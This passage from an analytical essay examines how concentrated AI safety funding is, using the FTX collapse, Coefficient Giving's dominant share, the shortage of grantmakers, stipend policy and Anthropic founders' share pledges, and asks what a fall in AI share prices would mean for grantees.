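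The largest funder has itself made much of the case against its dominance. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the organisation and Good Ventures account for a "concentrated share" of philanthropy in the field. The organisation admits that it was slow to see that technical safety research had become more valuable, and is glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, was already paying for some of it. It also reports that many of its best grantees want no single donor to provide more than half of their money. For such a grantee, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more.

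Coefficient Giving claims that it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The claim is partly an advertisement, because Coefficient Giving advises such donors and wants more of them. Having many donors protects the field if one of them loses a fortune, but donors who all follow Coefficient Giving's advice are less independent and may overlook the same researchers.

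Other supporters offered to replace the FTX money that the Alignment Research Center gave up, which suggests that having a second funder helps. But the center was an established organisation, and nobody has compared students with and without a second funder.

### Was the real problem fraud?

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* argued in December 2022 that FTX's failure through fraud showed why organisations should vet their donors carefully. It reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of that went to Anthropic, so the others shared roughly $30 million.

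A large charity can ask a donor for accounts, but a student with a $10,000 grant can't investigate a cryptocurrency exchange. Even professional grantmakers at the Future Fund did not know what was happening at FTX. Better checks would not have prevented the LTFF's shortage in 2023 either, because it came from falling donations and rising demand. Grantees faced clawbacks because of the fraud, but the fraud was not the reason they had so few other funders to turn to.

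### Can one large funder cushion a shock?

Some people might prefer one rich, stable funder to several weak ones. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy could replace some of the lost grants, while the LTFF soon ran short of money. Five funds like the LTFF would raise the effective number of sources, but they could all run out in the same bad quarter. The measure doesn't include how much each funder has saved.

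This is a good argument for reserves, but a weaker one for relying on a single funder. A large funder is most useful in a crisis that has not reduced its own wealth, and Open Philanthropy's losses were one reason it raised its bar for grants just when more people needed money.

### Money or evaluators' time?

More donors don't help if nobody has time to read applications. Staff at Coefficient Giving argue in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a shortage of grantmakers is now the main limit on AI safety. They expected to give about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work in 2026, but had closed a call for proposals because they didn't have enough staff to run it while also seeking out people to lead new projects.

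Manifund estimates that the 13 funders in its main table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including 75 at Coefficient Giving. If these funders give away the expected $1.85 billion in 2026, that will average about $13 million per full-time equivalent. At that rate, a grantmaker has a strong reason to spend a day on a larger grant rather than on a $30,000 application.

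*We're building grantmaking.ai* warned that the shortage of evaluators would be worst for small grants. Its organisers tested their new platform with a $1 million round and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but there was only enough money for 33 grants, which averaged about $30,000. The organisers had found a way to review many small requests, but in this round they needed more donors to fund all the good ones.

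BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, has also shown that small grants can be made quickly. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 rapid grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 career-transition grants, averaging about $59,000. Decisions took an average of 5 days for rapid grants and 12 days for career-transition grants. Nearly all of these grants date from 2026, so it is too early to know how well BlueDot chose the recipients.

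Coefficient Giving transferred its career-transition programme to BlueDot on 4 September 2026, along with a grant to support it. A fellow who finished MATS that December had to apply to BlueDot instead of Coefficient Giving. Applicants probably get a faster answer, but they have one fewer separate place to apply. At least $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised came from Coefficient Giving.

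Funds can share evaluators as well as donors. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh, who advises Lundin's fund, is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons too. An applicant Lundin has rejected at one may have to convince him again at the other, although Lightcone Commons has at least 13 other evaluators.

### Lower stipends

In the LTFF's report on 2022 and early 2023, Oliver Habryka wrote that he usually set stipends about 30% below what the person could earn in industry. He also thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover their extra costs. For someone who could earn $200,000 at a company, the two rules together give a stipend of $168,000 to $196,000.

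After the FTX collapse, Habryka wondered whether the fund should pay much less to cope better with funding shocks, even though some talented people would leave. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he said he was very unsure. He thought growing public concern about AI might bring in more money, and perhaps also more people, in which case wages could fall without a decision by the fund.

Suppose a fund has $600,000 and its grantees spend $4,000 a month. If it pays them $5,000 a month, it can fund 120 months of research, and if it pays $4,000, it can fund 150. If its income then falls by 20%, the lower rate still covers 120 months. But grantees on $5,000 can save $6,000 over a six-month grant, enough for another six weeks, while those on $4,000 save nothing.

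Lower stipends therefore protect the fund partly by making its grantees more vulnerable. They would help most if the fund kept the difference as a reserve for people whose grants were ending. If it spent the money on more grantees, the next shock would affect more people, each with less saved.

### Small grants and social circles

EA Funds acknowledged a more basic objection in its 2023 appeal. Small personal grants support people who move from one application to the next, and some of them might do more good in a technology company, government or a university. If so, more funders of such grants could keep people in insecure work for longer. The objection is strongest for grants that repeatedly fund the same person's independent research. A three-month grant that helps someone find out whether research suits them, or move into a job, costs little and has a clear end.

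The appeal also pointed out that the LTFF itself centralised funding decisions, because it asked many private donors to let one small group decide for them. Direct giving would have spread the decisions more widely, but most donors had neither the time nor the knowledge to judge a student's research plan, and students would have had trouble finding donors.

A former LTFF manager worried about who made these decisions. She had left the fund because of her work on the board of Effective Ventures after the FTX collapse, and later decided not to return because she had become sceptical of a system that mostly moved money within existing social circles with little supervision. She wanted the fund to hire full-time managers from a wider pool, even if they had less expertise.

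New donors would not necessarily solve this problem, because unknown applicants gain little if those donors ask the same few experts for advice. Open applications and evaluators from outside the field's usual networks would help such applicants more. Some newer funders do take open applications. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, accepts proposals from anyone at any career stage and aims to respond within 21 days.

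### Who pays in late 2026

Much more money was available in 2026 than in 2022, but most of it still came from a few sources:

| Funder | Expected for 2026 | Share | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000M | 54% | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | 13% | A stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | 11% | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $100M | 5% | Not stated |
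| Astralis Foundation | $100M | 5% | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64M | 3% | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Seven others | $138M | 7% | Mixed |

Few of these funders help newcomers directly. The OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety grants, Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself. They may still help indirectly by paying for jobs and fellowships.

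The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million clearly depends on an AI company's value. Other funders may also receive money from AI company staff, so the share of funding that depends on AI companies is probably higher than 13%. Some funders limit this exposure. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures would normally keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. But Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so a general fall in technology shares could still reduce what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures give.

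### The Anthropic fortunes

Donors connected with Anthropic could soon have far more to give than all of these funders. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was aiming to list on the stock market at a valuation of $2 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's valuation reached $1.5 trillion in November and that the pledges were worth $112 billion at the listing price.

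Anthropic (2026) set that price at $83 a share. Each $10 fall would reduce the value of the pledges by about $13.5 billion, more than 13 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI work in 2026. The founders can also change their minds, since the pledges are "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic matches its employees' gifts at up to three to one, so a charity could lose as much as $4 when an employee gives $1 less.

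Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health, animal welfare and politics. But if only 1% of the founders' pledges went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving's AI grants for a year.

Whether new money reduces concentration depends on who chooses the grants. Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff gave $1 billion a year to AI safety. If they set up one new fund with its own grantmakers, the effective number of funders would rise from 3.0 to 3.8. If they gave all of it through Coefficient Giving, the number would fall to 2.0. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, makes a similar point about donors who leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

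New donors from AI companies also create a conflict of interest. Researchers might hesitate to criticise a company whose employees fund their stipends, and the public might not trust their work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. An individual researcher with only one possible funder would find this rule much harder to follow.

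### The fall in AI shares

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) tied the next large increase in AI safety funding to the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. OpenAI delayed its listing, probably until 2027. Anthropic still listed, but at just about the worst time for the AI industry in recent memory, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026).

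No public report describes a funder cutting AI safety grants because share prices fell that autumn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both gave far more in 2026 than they had first expected, but they had made most of those decisions before November. Many Anthropic employees could not sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a lower price could not yet have reduced what they gave from those shares. Any effect is more likely to appear in 2027 grants.

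A crash in AI shares would affect grantees differently than the FTX collapse did. Jeff Kaufman, who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts from legitimately earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. People could keep grants they had already received, but those waiting for their next grant would lose out.

Those people might also find it harder to get a job. A researcher whose grant ended in 2023 could apply to AI companies, which did not depend on the same donors. If AI shares crashed, the companies might hire fewer people at the same time as their founders and staff had less to donate.
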